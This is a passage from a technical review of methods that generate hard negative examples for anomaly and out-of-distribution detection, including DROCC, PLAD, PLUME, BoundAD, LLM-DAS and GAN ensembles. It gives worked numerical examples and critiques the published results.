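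| Averages recorded in training | 0.384 | 0.345 |
| Current batch, 1 photograph | 0.649 | 0.709 |
| Current batch, 16 photographs | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Current batch, 64 photographs | 0.993 | 0.961 |
| Current batch, 256 photographs | 1.000 | 0.981 |

The perfect score requires knowing beforehand that 256 photographs all came from the same source, so that the model can judge them together as familiar or unfamiliar. This is much easier than judging one photograph, so the score is not evidence of perfect detection. If a single measurement separates two normal distributions by half a standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.64. Averaging 16 independent measurements from the same source raises it to 0.92, and averaging 64 raises it to 0.998. Pooling alone could therefore account for gains of about this size.

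In the final method, each batch contains patches from a single photograph, so the patches are either all in-distribution or all OOD. A modified layer normalises each photograph's patches separately, which lets the computer process several photographs at once without mixing their statistics. The photograph's score is the average over its patches. An engineer could apply the same method to a pump by cutting one recording into short windows.

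The benefit of adding more patches from one photograph soon levels off because the patches are not independent. AUROC on near-OOD photographs was 0.903 with 4 patches, 0.943 with 16, 0.951 with 64 and 0.953 with 512. Sixteen patches are enough to tile the photograph once, so any more must overlap.

Caetano and colleagues also retrained the model with instance normalisation, which rescales each patch by its own statistics. The AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.928 on near OOD photographs, from 0.966 to 0.937 on far ones, and from 0.972 to 0.862 on corrupted ones. Shared statistics thus matter most for detecting corruption, and the model detects unfamiliar objects fairly well without them. How they help is less clear, because normalisation removes each feature's average level and spread from the values it passes on. Caetano and colleagues leave a layer-by-layer analysis to future work.

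### DisCoPatch's results

The main test used 64 patches per photograph and averaged five training runs. The table compares DisCoPatch with the larger version of NNGuide, a method that adds a nearest-neighbour comparison to a classifier trained with class labels. FPR95 is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Test photographs | DisCoPatch AUROC | DisCoPatch FPR95 | NNGuide AUROC | NNGuide FPR95 |
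|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.958 | 19.8% | 0.847 | 54.7% |
| NINCO (near) | 0.943 | 39.0% | 0.937 | 28.9% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.991 | 3.6% | 0.999 | 1.8% |
| DTD, textures (far) | 0.964 | 18.9% | 0.958 | 17.0% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 0.944 | 29.7% | 0.977 | 10.8% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 0.972 | 10.6% | 0.785 | 61.6% |

These are strong results for a model trained without labels, though its advantage over NNGuide is uneven. On NINCO, DisCoPatch has the higher AUROC but misses more OOD photographs at the 5% threshold.

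The largest lead is on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. The paper's tables give an AUROC of 0.972, though its abstract gives 0.955. Averaged over the five strengths, the AUROC was 0.998 for Gaussian noise and 0.988 for Gaussian blur, which fits the explanation about fine detail. Detection was weakest on JPEG compression, with an average AUROC of 0.818 and a miss rate of 55%. The AUROC even fell as the compression became stronger, from 0.836 at the mildest level to 0.781 at the strongest.

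Whether a detector should reject these photographs depends on its purpose. A slightly brighter picture of a horse still shows a horse, yet DisCoPatch separates photographs with the mildest brightness changes from the originals with an AUROC of 0.914. This sensitivity is useful for detecting that a camera has drifted out of adjustment. In a system whose lighting changes during the day, it could cause many false alarms unless the training data covered the same changes.

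This sensitivity also makes the benchmark harder to interpret. According to the paper's list of sources, the ImageNet photographs came from a copy already reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, while the corrupted and foreign photographs came from elsewhere and were resized afterwards. Resizing and saving an image both alter its fine detail, so some of the score may reflect how the files were prepared. Testing familiar photographs put through the same steps as the OOD ones would help measure how much.

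### Guided diffusion

Diffusion models now produce far more realistic images than the generators above. They learn to remove noise from images, and they create a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. Guidance adjusts the image slightly at every step to raise or lower a chosen score, which can steer an existing model towards unusual images.

*GOOD* (2025) generates negatives for OOD detection using guidance from a classifier already trained on the in-distribution classes. One part of the guidance lowers the log-sum-exp of the classifier's logits, which tends to be high for familiar images. The other moves the image's internal features away from their nearest neighbours among the training images.

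The diffusion model stays fixed rather than being trained against the detector. As the detector improves, the generator therefore cannot drift towards copying the data, but it also does not adapt its negatives to new weaknesses in the detector. Training the classifier requires class labels, so the method as it stands is not one-class detection. However, the push based on nearest neighbours needs only a set of features, which a network trained without labels could in principle supply.

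## Negatives made by altering real examples

A generator that starts from noise has to learn what the data look like before it can produce anything close to them. Another approach is to alter a real example until it counts as a negative. The difficulty is deciding how much to alter it. A healthy pump reading altered by a thousandth is still a healthy reading, while one altered beyond recognition is an easy negative that does little to improve the classifier.

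### DROCC's search around each example

*DROCC* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) sets the distance with a radius r that the designer chooses. Each negative must lie in a shell around a real example x, at least r away from x and at most γr away, where γ is usually 2. Training starts with some rounds on real examples alone. After that, each round has five steps:

1. Take a batch of real examples and add random noise h to each one.
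2. Compute the classifier's loss on x + h as if the correct label were "negative", and move h a short, fixed distance in the direction that raises this loss fastest.
3. If x + h is now outside the shell, move it straight towards or away from x until it reaches the nearest edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Label the final x + h as a negative, and update the classifier on the real examples and the negatives together.

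The loss in step 2 is highest where the classifier accepts its input, so the search moves towards points that the classifier wrongly accepts. For step 3, suppose r = 1 and γ = 2. If h is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5, so the method doubles it to (0.6, 0.8). If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the method shrinks it to (1.2, 1.6). If h is (0.9, 1.2), its length is 1.5, so the method does not change it.

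The classifier's weights θ minimise

λ‖θ‖² + Σ [−log f(xᵢ) + μ·max(−log(1 − f(x̃ᵢ)))],

where λ penalises large weights, μ is the weight on the negatives, and the maximum is over all points x̃ᵢ in the shell around xᵢ. Adversarial training, a standard way to make classifiers resist small changes to their inputs, uses a similar search. It looks inside a small ball around each example and keeps the example's label, whereas DROCC looks outside the ball and reverses the label.

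Deep SVDD can collapse to a constant output because its loss includes only in-distribution examples. If a DROCC network mapped every input to the same point, a real example and its negative would get the same output f, and their combined loss would be −log f − μ·log(1 − f). This is at least 1.39 when μ = 1 and at least 0.95 when μ = 0.5, while a network that separates the two can bring the loss close to zero. An unrestricted adversary could still make the constant classifier optimal by copying the data, but the minimum distance r keeps each negative away from the example it was made from.

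### The assumption about the data's shape

DROCC labels a point as a negative based only on its position. Goyal and colleagues justify this by assuming that the in-distribution data lie on a well-sampled, low-dimensional surface (a manifold) that is almost flat over short distances. For example, each photograph of a cup on a turntable contains thousands of pixel values, but if only the cup's angle changes, the photographs trace a curve through the space of possible images. A short piece of that curve is nearly straight. If the training photographs are close together along the curve, most images that are more than a small distance from every training photograph are not photographs of the cup.

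In the original definition, a negative must be at least r away from every training example. Checking this for every negative takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm measures the distance only from the example it started with. Suppose healthy readings lie on a line at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with r = 1 and γ = 2. The shell around 0 then contains the healthy readings at 1 and 1.5, and the search could label a copy of either as a negative.

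With many features, a random direction rarely leads to another normal point. If the normal data lie on a 10-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random step of length 16 moves about 0.9 along the surface and almost 16 away from it. But the search climbs towards points that the classifier accepts, and these include other normal examples. Goyal and colleagues report that in practice the search does not find normal points. They also recommend a lower weight on the negatives as a precaution, although they used the full weight, μ = 1, for four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

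### Choosing the radius

If r is too large, the negatives are far from the data, and the classifier can separate them with a loose boundary that also accepts many anomalies. If r is too small, the output has to fall from near 1 to near 0 over a short distance. The raw score drops by 4.4 when the output goes from 0.9 to 0.1, so at r = 0.1 it has to change by 44 per unit of distance. The classifier may then overfit, or training may fail because the network cannot find a separating boundary. There are no labels between the example and the shell, whereas in signed-distance training the target output changes gradually with distance.

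Goyal and colleagues standardise each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and recommend a radius near √d/2, where d is the number of features. For CIFAR-10, this is about 28, but they used radii ranging from 8 for airplanes and cars to 40 for birds. For two medical tables, with 6 and 274 features, they used 2.5 and 16, which are closer to √d. A designer who has only normal examples cannot measure the miss rate, and so has no direct way to choose between such values.

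Uninformative features make the radius harder to choose. In one test, Goyal and colleagues placed the data along a sine wave in two features and filled eight more with random noise. The noise pushed normal examples apart, so the method needed a radius of about 3.2. That was too large to follow the wave, so the boundary was inaccurate.

Their remedy, DROCC-LF, weights each feature by how strongly it affects the classifier's output, but it needs some real negatives to learn these weights. It is meant for tasks such as detecting the wake word "Marvin", where some other words are available as negatives but nobody can collect them all. In a simpler version of this task, the researchers trained classifiers on handwritten 0s and 1s, then added 0s with half their pixels erased to the test negatives. With the threshold set to accept 3% of the negatives, an ordinary classifier recognised only 54% of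 the genuine 0s. Adding DROCC's search raised this to 98.2%, and DROCC-LF reached 99.4%.

### DROCC's results

In the main image test, one CIFAR-10 class was normal and the other nine were anomalies. The table gives the AUROC for some of the classes and the average over all ten. The nearest-neighbour method scores an image by its distance from the closest training image. "Random negatives" is a version of DROCC that draws points from the shell at random instead of searching for hard ones.

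| Normal class | Deep SVDD | Nearest neighbour | Random negatives | DROCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.617 | 0.690 | 0.797 | 0.817 |
| Bird | 0.508 | 0.683 | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Deer | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.561 | 0.736 |
| Frog | 0.677 | 0.724 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| Truck | 0.731 | 0.433 | 0.708 | 0.762 |
| Average of all ten | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.693 | 0.742 |

About half of DROCC's lead over Deep SVDD remains when the negatives are random. The adversarial search for negatives improved the results for seven classes and made almost no difference for the other three. Its largest effect was on deer, where it raised the AUROC by 0.175.

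The listed settings suggest that the search stayed close to its random starting points. For nine of the ten classes, each step moved the negative by only 0.001, while the radius was at least 8. Even a thousand steps would move it only about 1. A small move can still change a network's output a lot, so the search may have found harder negatives without exploring much of the shell.

The nearest-neighbour method is an important comparison because it also assumes that anomalies are far from the training examples, but doesn't train a network. It beat DROCC on birds and deer. In artificial tests with data along a sine wave or inside a sphere, it separated the anomalies perfectly at every distance tested, while DROCC's AUROC ranged from 0.968 to 1. On trucks, the nearest-neighbour method's AUROC was below chance, so distance between raw pixels is a poor guide for some classes. DROCC's network must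 help there, even though DROCC also defines its negatives by pixel distance.

DROCC also did well on larger photographs and on other kinds of data. On ten ImageNet classes, it averaged 0.728, against 0.633 for Deep SVDD, and scored lower only on golf balls. On recordings of brain activity that included epileptic seizures, it reached 0.982, compared with 0.972 for the next best method. Detecting the spoken word "Marvin" among other words was harder, and DROCC's 0.702 was only slightly above Deep SVDD's 0.684.

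Goyal and colleagues reported the F1 score for tables, which combines the share of alarms that are real anomalies with the share of anomalies that the method catches. DROCC scored 0.69 on Arrhythmia, a table of heart measurements, and the best competing method scored 0.54.

### PLAD's learned perturbations

A second network can learn how to alter each example, so no search is needed. In *Perturbation Learning Based Anomaly Detection* (Cai and Fan, 2022), this network, the perturbator, takes an example x and outputs a multiplier α and an offset β for every feature. The negative is x̃ = α·x + β. For example, if x = (2, 5), α = (1.1, 0.9) and β = (0.3, 0), the negative is (2.5, 4.5).

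The method, PLAD, minimises the average over the training examples of

−log f(x) − log(1 − f(x̃)) + λ(‖α − 1‖² + ‖β‖²).

The first two terms are the usual classification loss. The last term penalises the size of the change and is zero when every multiplier is 1 and every offset is 0. In the main version, the perturbator is a variational autoencoder, so it learns a distribution of changes for each example and draws from it.

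The classifier and the perturbator minimise the same loss, so the perturbator is trained to produce altered examples that the classifier rejects. In DROCC, by contrast, the search maximises the classifier's loss on the negatives. Cai and Fan call their problem non-adversarial and present this as an advantage, because training two networks against each other is often unstable.

Only the penalty on perturbation size, weighted by λ, keeps PLAD's negatives hard. Suppose a healthy reading has the value 0, the classifier's boundary is at 0.5, and the raw score for "negative" rises by 4 per unit. With λ = 0.05, the best perturbation moves the reading to 1.34, well past the boundary, and with λ = 0.5 it moves the reading to 0.83. With λ = 5, it moves the reading only to 0.28, which the classifier still accepts, so the classifier has to tighten its boundary. As λ grows further, the negative approaches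 a copy of the healthy reading, because PLAD sets no minimum distance between them.

Cai and Fan chose this penalty over ordinary distance because a point in the middle of the data has to move further than one near the edge before it becomes abnormal. But if the features are centred on zero, the penalty for a move of a given size is highest for points in the middle. The lowest possible penalty for moving a feature with value x by Δ is Δ²/(1 + x²), so moving by 1 has a penalty of 1 at x = 0 but only 0.1 at x = 3. Cai and Fan say that PLAD makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary, but the penalty is still lower for some directions and positions than others.

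### PLAD's results and two reruns

PLAD's AUROC averaged 0.751 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Its F1 score on Arrhythmia was 0.71, against 0.62 for the next best method, and on Thyroid, another table of medical data, it nearly matched the best two methods. The perturbator's randomness helped, since replacing the perturbator with an ordinary autoencoder lowered the CIFAR-10 average to 0.723.

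Cai and Fan also trained on 10,000 normal images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, without class labels, and made the anomalies by averaging pairs of test images pixel by pixel. PLAD reached an AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.636 for Deep SVDD and 0.609 for DROCC. These anomalies look like double exposures, so the test measures sensitivity to mixed images rather than to unfamiliar objects.

The best λ depended on the class. Cai and Fan recommend values from 5 to 50 for CIFAR-10, with different learning rates and training algorithms for different classes. Detection generally improved as λ rose, then declined, usually mildly, when λ became too large. PLAD has fewer settings than DROCC, but its settings still need tuning.

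Later researchers have had trouble matching the published scores of both methods. When Cai and Fan ran DROCC's official code, its average on CIFAR-10 was 0.699 instead of 0.742, and its F1 score on Arrhythmia was 0.32 instead of 0.69. When Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025) ran PLAD with λ = 5 for every class in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, its average fell from 0.751 to 0.702. The fixed λ does not explain the whole drop, because the original experiment also used λ = 5 for deer, and that score still fell from 0.716 to 0.592. Differences of 0.04 or 0.05 between these methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

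### Perturbing features instead of pixels

Hermary and colleagues revised PLAD in response to a bias in common image benchmarks. Animals and vehicles are upright in most photographs, so a method can treat rotated photographs as anomalies or train a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. The best methods on CIFAR-10 do this, and one reaches an average AUROC of 0.969. But rotation is of little help with images of satellites, which appear at every angle.

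Goyal and colleagues had already measured this weakness by comparing DROCC with GEOM, which trains a network to recognise rotations, flips and other changes to normal images. On the original CIFAR-10 photographs, GEOM averaged 0.860 and DROCC 0.742. When they added flipped images and images rotated by up to 30 degrees to the data, GEOM fell to 0.691, while DROCC fell only to 0.716.

PLAD and its revision, PLUME, do not use rotations, so they avoid this bias. Instead of pixels, PLUME works on features from ResNet50, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. ResNet50 stays fixed while the perturbator and a small classifier train on its output.

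PLUME also changes how α and β alter an example x. It multiplies α by the dot product β·x and adds the result to x. For example, if x = (1, 2), α = (1.1, 0.9) and β = (0.1, −0.2), then β·x = 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.3, and the negative is (1, 2) − 0.3 × (1.1, 0.9) = (0.67, 1.73). PLUME uses the same penalty as PLAD, which pulls every entry of α towards 1, so a strong penalty makes all the features shift by nearly the same amount.

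The loss also has a contrastive term, which pulls the classifier's internal representations of normal examples together and pushes those of the negatives away. Hermary and colleagues call PLAD's strategy adversarial and say they adopt it, but their networks again minimise one shared loss.

PLUME averaged 0.834 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 5 for every class, and 0.845 with the best λ chosen for each class. The table shows the separate effects of the perturbation and the contrastive term, using the same ResNet50 features each time.

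| How the method alters the features | Without contrastive term | With contrastive term |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise | 0.775 | 0.737 |
| PLAD's multiplier and offset | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| PLUME's change | 0.768 | 0.834 |

Adding random noise to good features worked better than PLAD did on pixels, and PLAD's learned changes did worse than random noise. PLUME's perturbator helped only when combined with the contrastive term. Much of PLUME's improvement over PLAD probably comes from ResNet50's pretraining on ImageNet, so the comparison with methods trained only on CIFAR-10 is uneven.

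The test on data without a usual orientation used SPARK, a set of artificial images of objects in orbit. Ten kinds of satellite counted as normal and debris as anomalous. PLUME's AUROC was 0.77 and PLAD's was 0.69. On CIFAR-100, with each of 20 groups of related classes taken as normal in turn, PLUME averaged 0.803 and PLAD averaged 0.638. Hermary and colleagues kept the best-performing version of the model from each training run, and selecting it requires labelled anomalies.

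### Altering the reconstruction of a time series

*BoundAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes negatives for time series by altering a reconstruction network rather than the data itself. The network first learns to reconstruct short windows of normal readings. The method then changes the network's weights slightly, passes a normal window through it, and labels the output as a negative.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, sets the size of each change. It receives the recent reconstruction errors and the previous change. A fixed rule sets the direction:

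- If the error is above a chosen band, the change moves the weights in the direction that reduces it.
- If the error is below the band, the change moves the weights in the direction that increases it.
- If the error is within the band, the weights stay the same and the ordinary reconstruction becomes the negative.

The controller's reward is how much a change reduces the distance between the error and a target value, plus 1 if the new error falls within the band. Suppose the band runs from 0.02 to 0.04 and the target is 0.03. A change that raises the error from 0.01 to 0.025 reduces the distance from 0.02 to 0.005, so the reward is 1.015.

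The reward does not depend on the detector, so the controller never learns which negatives are hard for the detector. It learns to produce reconstructions whose error falls within a given band, on the assumption that these lie near the edge of the normal data. Someone has to choose this band, which plays much the same role as DROCC's radius.

The method first trains an encoder to place each normal window closer to a lightly altered copy of itself than to its negative. It then adds several reference points, called prototypes, and trains them to lie close to the normal windows and far from the negatives. A new window's anomaly score is its squared distance from the nearest prototype.

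Wang and colleagues report two small tests. In the first, where the anomalies disrupted a seasonal pattern, the AUROC was 0.961, and the detector caught 73 of 84 anomalies with no false alarms among 297 normal cases. In the second, where the anomalies were isolated points, the AUROC was 0.944, and the detector caught 48 of 55 anomalies but raised 22 false alarms among 326 normal cases (6.7%). An isolated point affects only a small part of a window, which makes it easier to confuse with normal variation.

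These results do not show whether the controller helps, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the method with another detector or with a fixed change to the weights. They describe the work as preliminary and call for tests on larger datasets.

### Using a language model to write the generator

*LLM as an Algorithmist* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-DAS, a method meant to improve an existing detector by altering rows in a table. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a description of the detector's algorithm and writes a Python program to generate rows that should be hard for the detector to classify. The model is not given the data, which keeps private records out of the prompt and lets an engineer reuse the program on other tables. When the program runs, it has access to the training rows and the detector's scores.

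For isolation forest, which relies on random splits, the program picks the normal rows with the highest anomaly scores and moves them into emptier parts of the space, in a way that should not make them much easier to separate. A new classifier, such as a decision tree, learns to distinguish the altered rows from the normal ones. By default, there is one altered row for every ten training rows. The final anomaly score is the sum of the original detector's score and the new classifier's, after rescaling both to the same range.

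Ye and colleagues tested this on five detectors and 36 datasets. They trained on half the normal rows and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies.

| Detector | Average AUROC alone | Average gain | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.735 | 0.033 | 27 of 36 |
| Isolation forest | 0.756 | 0.039 | 28 of 36 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.714 | 0.044 | 25 of 36 |
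| ECOD | 0.706 | 0.040 | 26 of 36 |
| DRL | 0.851 | 0.027 | 21 of 36 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and even DRL, the strongest of the five, improved on most datasets. Ye and colleagues report a relative improvement of 84% in the area under the precision-recall curve for the one-class support vector machine. That figure is the average of the percentage gains on each dataset, so a few very low starting scores can inflate it. The average score rose from 0.530 to 0.602, about 14%.

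Ye and colleagues tested whether the program needs to suit the detector by trying three programs with the one-class support vector machine on seven datasets. The program written for that detector raised the average area under the precision-recall curve by 0.030, though it lowered the score on two datasets, by 0.053 and 0.087. The program for isolation forest raised the average by 0.008, and the one for principal component analysis lowered it by 0.021. Detection also got worse when the researchers withheld the detector's description or its scores from the language model, or told it to alter random rows instead of borderline ones.

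Like OMASGAN, LLM-DAS does not adapt its negatives to the classifier that trains on them, so they may be hard only for the original detector. The method also does not check that an altered row is abnormal. The language model can reason about the detector's weaknesses, but it does not see the data, so it cannot tell whether, for example, a patient with the altered measurements would be ill.

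## Gaps in coverage, mislabelled negatives and when to stop

A classifier trained on generated hard negatives can still learn a bad boundary. The negatives may lie on only one side of the data, or some may be normal examples labelled as anomalies. The detector's quality can also vary widely from one training step to the next, and an engineer who has only normal data cannot measure this.

### Negatives on one side of the data

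Take the earlier example of normally distributed pump readings with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the generator gets stuck at a mean of 3. The best classifier then outputs

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(3x − 4.5)).

The classifier's output equals one half at x = 1.5, so it rejects readings above 1.5 and has a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. At x = −10 the output is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, which is higher than the 0.989 for a typical healthy reading of 0. The AUROC is therefore close to 1 for faults that raise the reading to 10 and close to 0 for faults that lower it to −10.

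If half the negatives came from a normal distribution with mean −3 instead, the classifier would accept only readings between −1.73 and 1.73. With a single feature, the negatives only have to cover two sides of the data, but with more features they have to cover a whole surface around it.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that generated negatives left gaps in coverage even in two dimensions. Their data formed two round clusters, 20 units apart. They trained the generator from *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, which aims to produce samples that look real but leave a classifier undecided. In the original demonstration, the samples surrounded the data, but the classifier had already trained on negatives placed there. Without that prior training, and after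 much tuning, the samples lay close to the clusters but covered only part of their edges. The generator's loss rewards each sample for being near the boundary but does not require the samples to spread out.

### Inputs far from every negative

Negatives near the data also leave most of the input space without training examples. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers* relies on the intuition that the effect of nearby negatives might spread to the whole region outside the data. Vernekar and colleagues argue that the effect usually does not spread this far when the classifier is only trained to give the negatives equal probability for every class.

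A ReLU classifier can assign equal probabilities to negatives near the data and still become confident far away. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. Along a straight line leading away from the data, the last region goes on forever, and within it each class's raw score changes at a constant rate. The class whose score rises fastest eventually gets nearly all the probability. For example, if two classes start with equal scores that rise by 2 and 1 per unit of distance, the classifier's confidence is 0.73 at a distance of 1 and 0.99995 at a distance of 10.

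Vernekar and colleagues recommend adding an extra class for the negatives. If that class's score rises fastest in every outward direction, the classifier rejects everything far from the data. The researchers trained classifiers with and without the extra class on negatives near two clusters of in-distribution data, then tested them on points from a square 100 units wide. The classifier without the extra class confidently assigned many distant points to one of the clusters, while the one with it rejected the distant points. When the training negatives filled the square, both classifiers worked. The researchers do not prove that the extra class always helps.

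A one-class classifier trained with negatives already has such a class, but it still needs negatives on every side of the normal data. In the pump example, the raw score for "healthy" is 4.5 − 3x, which falls without limit toward the negatives on the right but also rises without limit to the left, where there are none.

### Building negatives around each image

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav et al., 2019) replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder that encodes each MNIST image as eight numbers. Changing these numbers moves the decoded image along eight directions, and it should still look like a digit. The method moves a real image by between 0.1 and 1 in a random direction at right angles to all eight, which should take it away from the digits. Most of these moves change the background but not the strokes.

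The method also makes negatives with unusual strokes by fitting a normal distribution to the codes of each class, sampling from the surface of the ellipsoid that encloses 95% of them, and decoding the samples.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 776 directions lie at right angles to the eight. Vernekar and colleagues offer this number as an intuitive measure of how many negatives a boundary needs, though they derive no formula. Placing one negative on each side along each direction would take 1,552 per image, or about 93 million for the 60,000 training images. Even those would leave most combinations of directions uncovered, because the share of directions within 60 degrees of any given one falls from a third in two dimensions to about one in 10⁵⁰ in 776.

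A few negatives per image were enough to improve detection, presumably because the network generalises between directions. The table gives the AUROC for the same kind of classifier trained without negatives, with negatives from the GAN, and with negatives from the autoencoder.

| In-distribution images | OOD images | No negatives | GAN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 0.936 | 0.930 | 0.996 |
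| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.987 |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.938 |
| Fashion-MNIST classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST classes 5–9 | 0.801 | 0.895 | 0.925 |

The GAN's negatives made detection worse in three of the four tests, which fits their poor coverage in the plane. The autoencoder's negatives helped most in detecting inputs from other datasets but did not help with held-out digits. The classifiers and the autoencoder all used class labels. Without labels, a single ellipsoid would have to enclose the codes of every class, including any empty space between them.

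### Keeping every discriminator

A generator does not have to surround the data all at once if the detector remembers each place it has visited. Ermaliuc, Stamate and colleagues, in *Creating Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Network Discriminators for One-class Classification*, repeat three steps:

1. Train the generator against all the discriminators so far, until its samples reach a region that they still accept.
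2. Train a new, very small discriminator to separate the real examples from these samples, with extra weight on accepting the real ones.
3. Add the new discriminator to the ensemble.

An input's score is the product of all the discriminators' outputs, so one very low output can be enough to reject it. In the pump example, the discriminator trained against readings around 3 accepts a reading of −10, but the one trained against readings around −3 gives it an output of about 10⁻¹¹. A healthy reading of 0 gets 0.989 from each, so its score is 0.978.

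With many discriminators, the product of their outputs can become misleading. A discriminator trained on negatives from one side of the data often gives a higher output to an anomaly on the opposite side than to a normal example. Suppose a normal example gets 0.95 from each of 250 discriminators, while an anomaly gets 0.01 from one and 0.99 from the other 249. The normal example scores 0.000003 and the anomaly 0.0008, so the ensemble ranks the anomaly as more normal.

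In every experiment, Ermaliuc and colleagues saw detection improve sharply in the early rounds and then slowly decline. They left the problem unsolved and used 250 rounds throughout.

The ensemble's AUROC averaged 0.979 on MNIST and 0.742 on CIFAR-10, with one class as normal. OCGAN, which searches an autoencoder's codes for images of the wrong class, had reached 0.975 and 0.657. The ensemble's largest gains on MNIST were for 2 and 8, which detectors often confuse with simpler digits. Ermaliuc and colleagues suggest that some distorted 8s look like a 3 or a 9, so the discriminators learn to reject those shapes.

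### A penalty on crowded negatives

The generator's loss can also reward variety directly. In *UQGAN*, Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022) generate separate negatives around each labelled class, an approach they call shielding. Their generator produces codes for an autoencoder. For each real code, they draw lines to the generated codes of the same class and measure the angle between every pair of lines. Each pair adds −log(a/180) to the loss, where a is the angle in degrees. This term is 0 for opposite directions, 0.69 for a right angle and 4.6 for an angle of 1.8 degrees.

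On MNIST, the penalty made the generated digits visibly more varied, and detection was comparatively poor without it. The effect was less clear on CIFAR-10, which Oberdiek and colleagues attribute to the higher dimension of their codes, which have 128 numbers. Random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so randomly scattered negatives already have a penalty close to 0.69 per pair. The penalty can stop a generator from producing the same sample repeatedly, but in so many dimensions its value is nearly the same for good and sparse coverage.

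With five CIFAR-10 classes as in-distribution, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.733 for a classifier trained with the older GAN's negatives. Like the full method, GEN generates negatives from an autoencoder's codes, but it has no angle penalty. It reached 0.860, so most of the gain may come from the autoencoder.

The method also uses real images from the other classes as negatives for each class. Performance fell greatly when the method used only generated negatives, which are the only negatives a one-class learner has.

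### Normal examples among the negatives

Covering the boundary closely makes it more likely that some negatives are in-distribution. Suppose a share c of the negatives comes from the data distribution, with density p, and the rest comes from a distribution with density q. The negatives then have density cp + (1 − c)q. With equal weight on data and negatives, the best classifier outputs

f(x) = p/(p + cp + (1 − c)q) = 1/(1 + c + (1 − c)q/p).

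Without contamination, the output would be 1/(1 + q/p). Both outputs fall as q/p rises, so for any c below 1 they rank inputs in the same order and give the same AUROC.

| q/p | Output at c = 0 | Output at c = 0.2 | Output at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Contamination shifts the boundary for a given threshold, except at a threshold of one half with equal weights, where it stays at q = p. At a threshold of 0.8, a classifier with c = 0.8 would reject everything, because its output never exceeds 0.56. An engineer can avoid the shift by choosing the threshold that rejects, say, 5% of held-out normal examples.

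Unequal weights make a fixed threshold more likely to fail. With 30 negatives per real example, as in one method tested on network traffic, the highest possible output is 1/(1 + 30c). If c exceeds 1/30, a classifier with a threshold of 1/2 rejects every input.

The ranking is preserved only if the contamination is an even sample of the data, and a generator trained to find wrongly accepted examples is not trained to sample evenly. Suppose a pump spends half its time idling, and half the negatives are copies of idling readings. The optimal classifier's output for an idling reading falls from about 1 to 0.5, while its output for a suspicious non-idling reading with q/p = 0.5 rises from 0.67 to 0.8. The detector therefore ranks the suspicious reading as more normal than idling.

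Small samples cause the same unevenness by chance. A region that contains, on average, five real examples and one mislabelled negative has a 37% chance of containing no mislabelled negatives and an 8% chance of containing three or more. A flexible network can fit this random variation. A less flexible network has a different problem, because contamination brings the best outputs closer together. Between q/p = 0.1 and q/p = 1, the best output changes by 0.41 on clean data but by only 0.05 at c = 0.8, and the network's approximation error can easily exceed 0.05.

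### Learning from unreliable negatives

Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, show that detection gets worse as more of the negatives contain objects from the known classes. A generator trained on horses, for example, may produce a recognisable horse as a negative. Their method, ATOL, creates an artificial detection task in which every label is correct by construction, rather than trying to filter out such images.

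ATOL labels each generated image by the input noise that produced it. It marks out a small cluster of noise values for each known class and treats images generated from these clusters as artificial in-distribution data. Images generated from the rest of the noise space are the artificial negatives. To keep the two sets apart, ATOL trains the generator so that distant noise values produce images that are also far apart.

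The classifier learns this task alongside the real one. Another term in its loss pulls its features for artificial images of each class towards its features for real images of the same class. If these features match, any input whose features differ from those of the artificial in-distribution data also differs in its features from the real data. Zheng and colleagues prove this under the assumptions that the two artificial sets do not overlap, that the classifier separates them almost perfectly, and that the real and artificial in-distribution features have nearly the same distribution. The last assumption is demanding, and training encourages it but does not guarantee it.

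The table gives the average miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with the older methods rerun by Zheng and colleagues.

| Source of negatives | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN samples near the boundary | 55.6% | 76.7% | 85.5% |
| Vernekar and colleagues' approach | 26.7% | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| ATOL | 14.7% | 55.2% | 51.8% |

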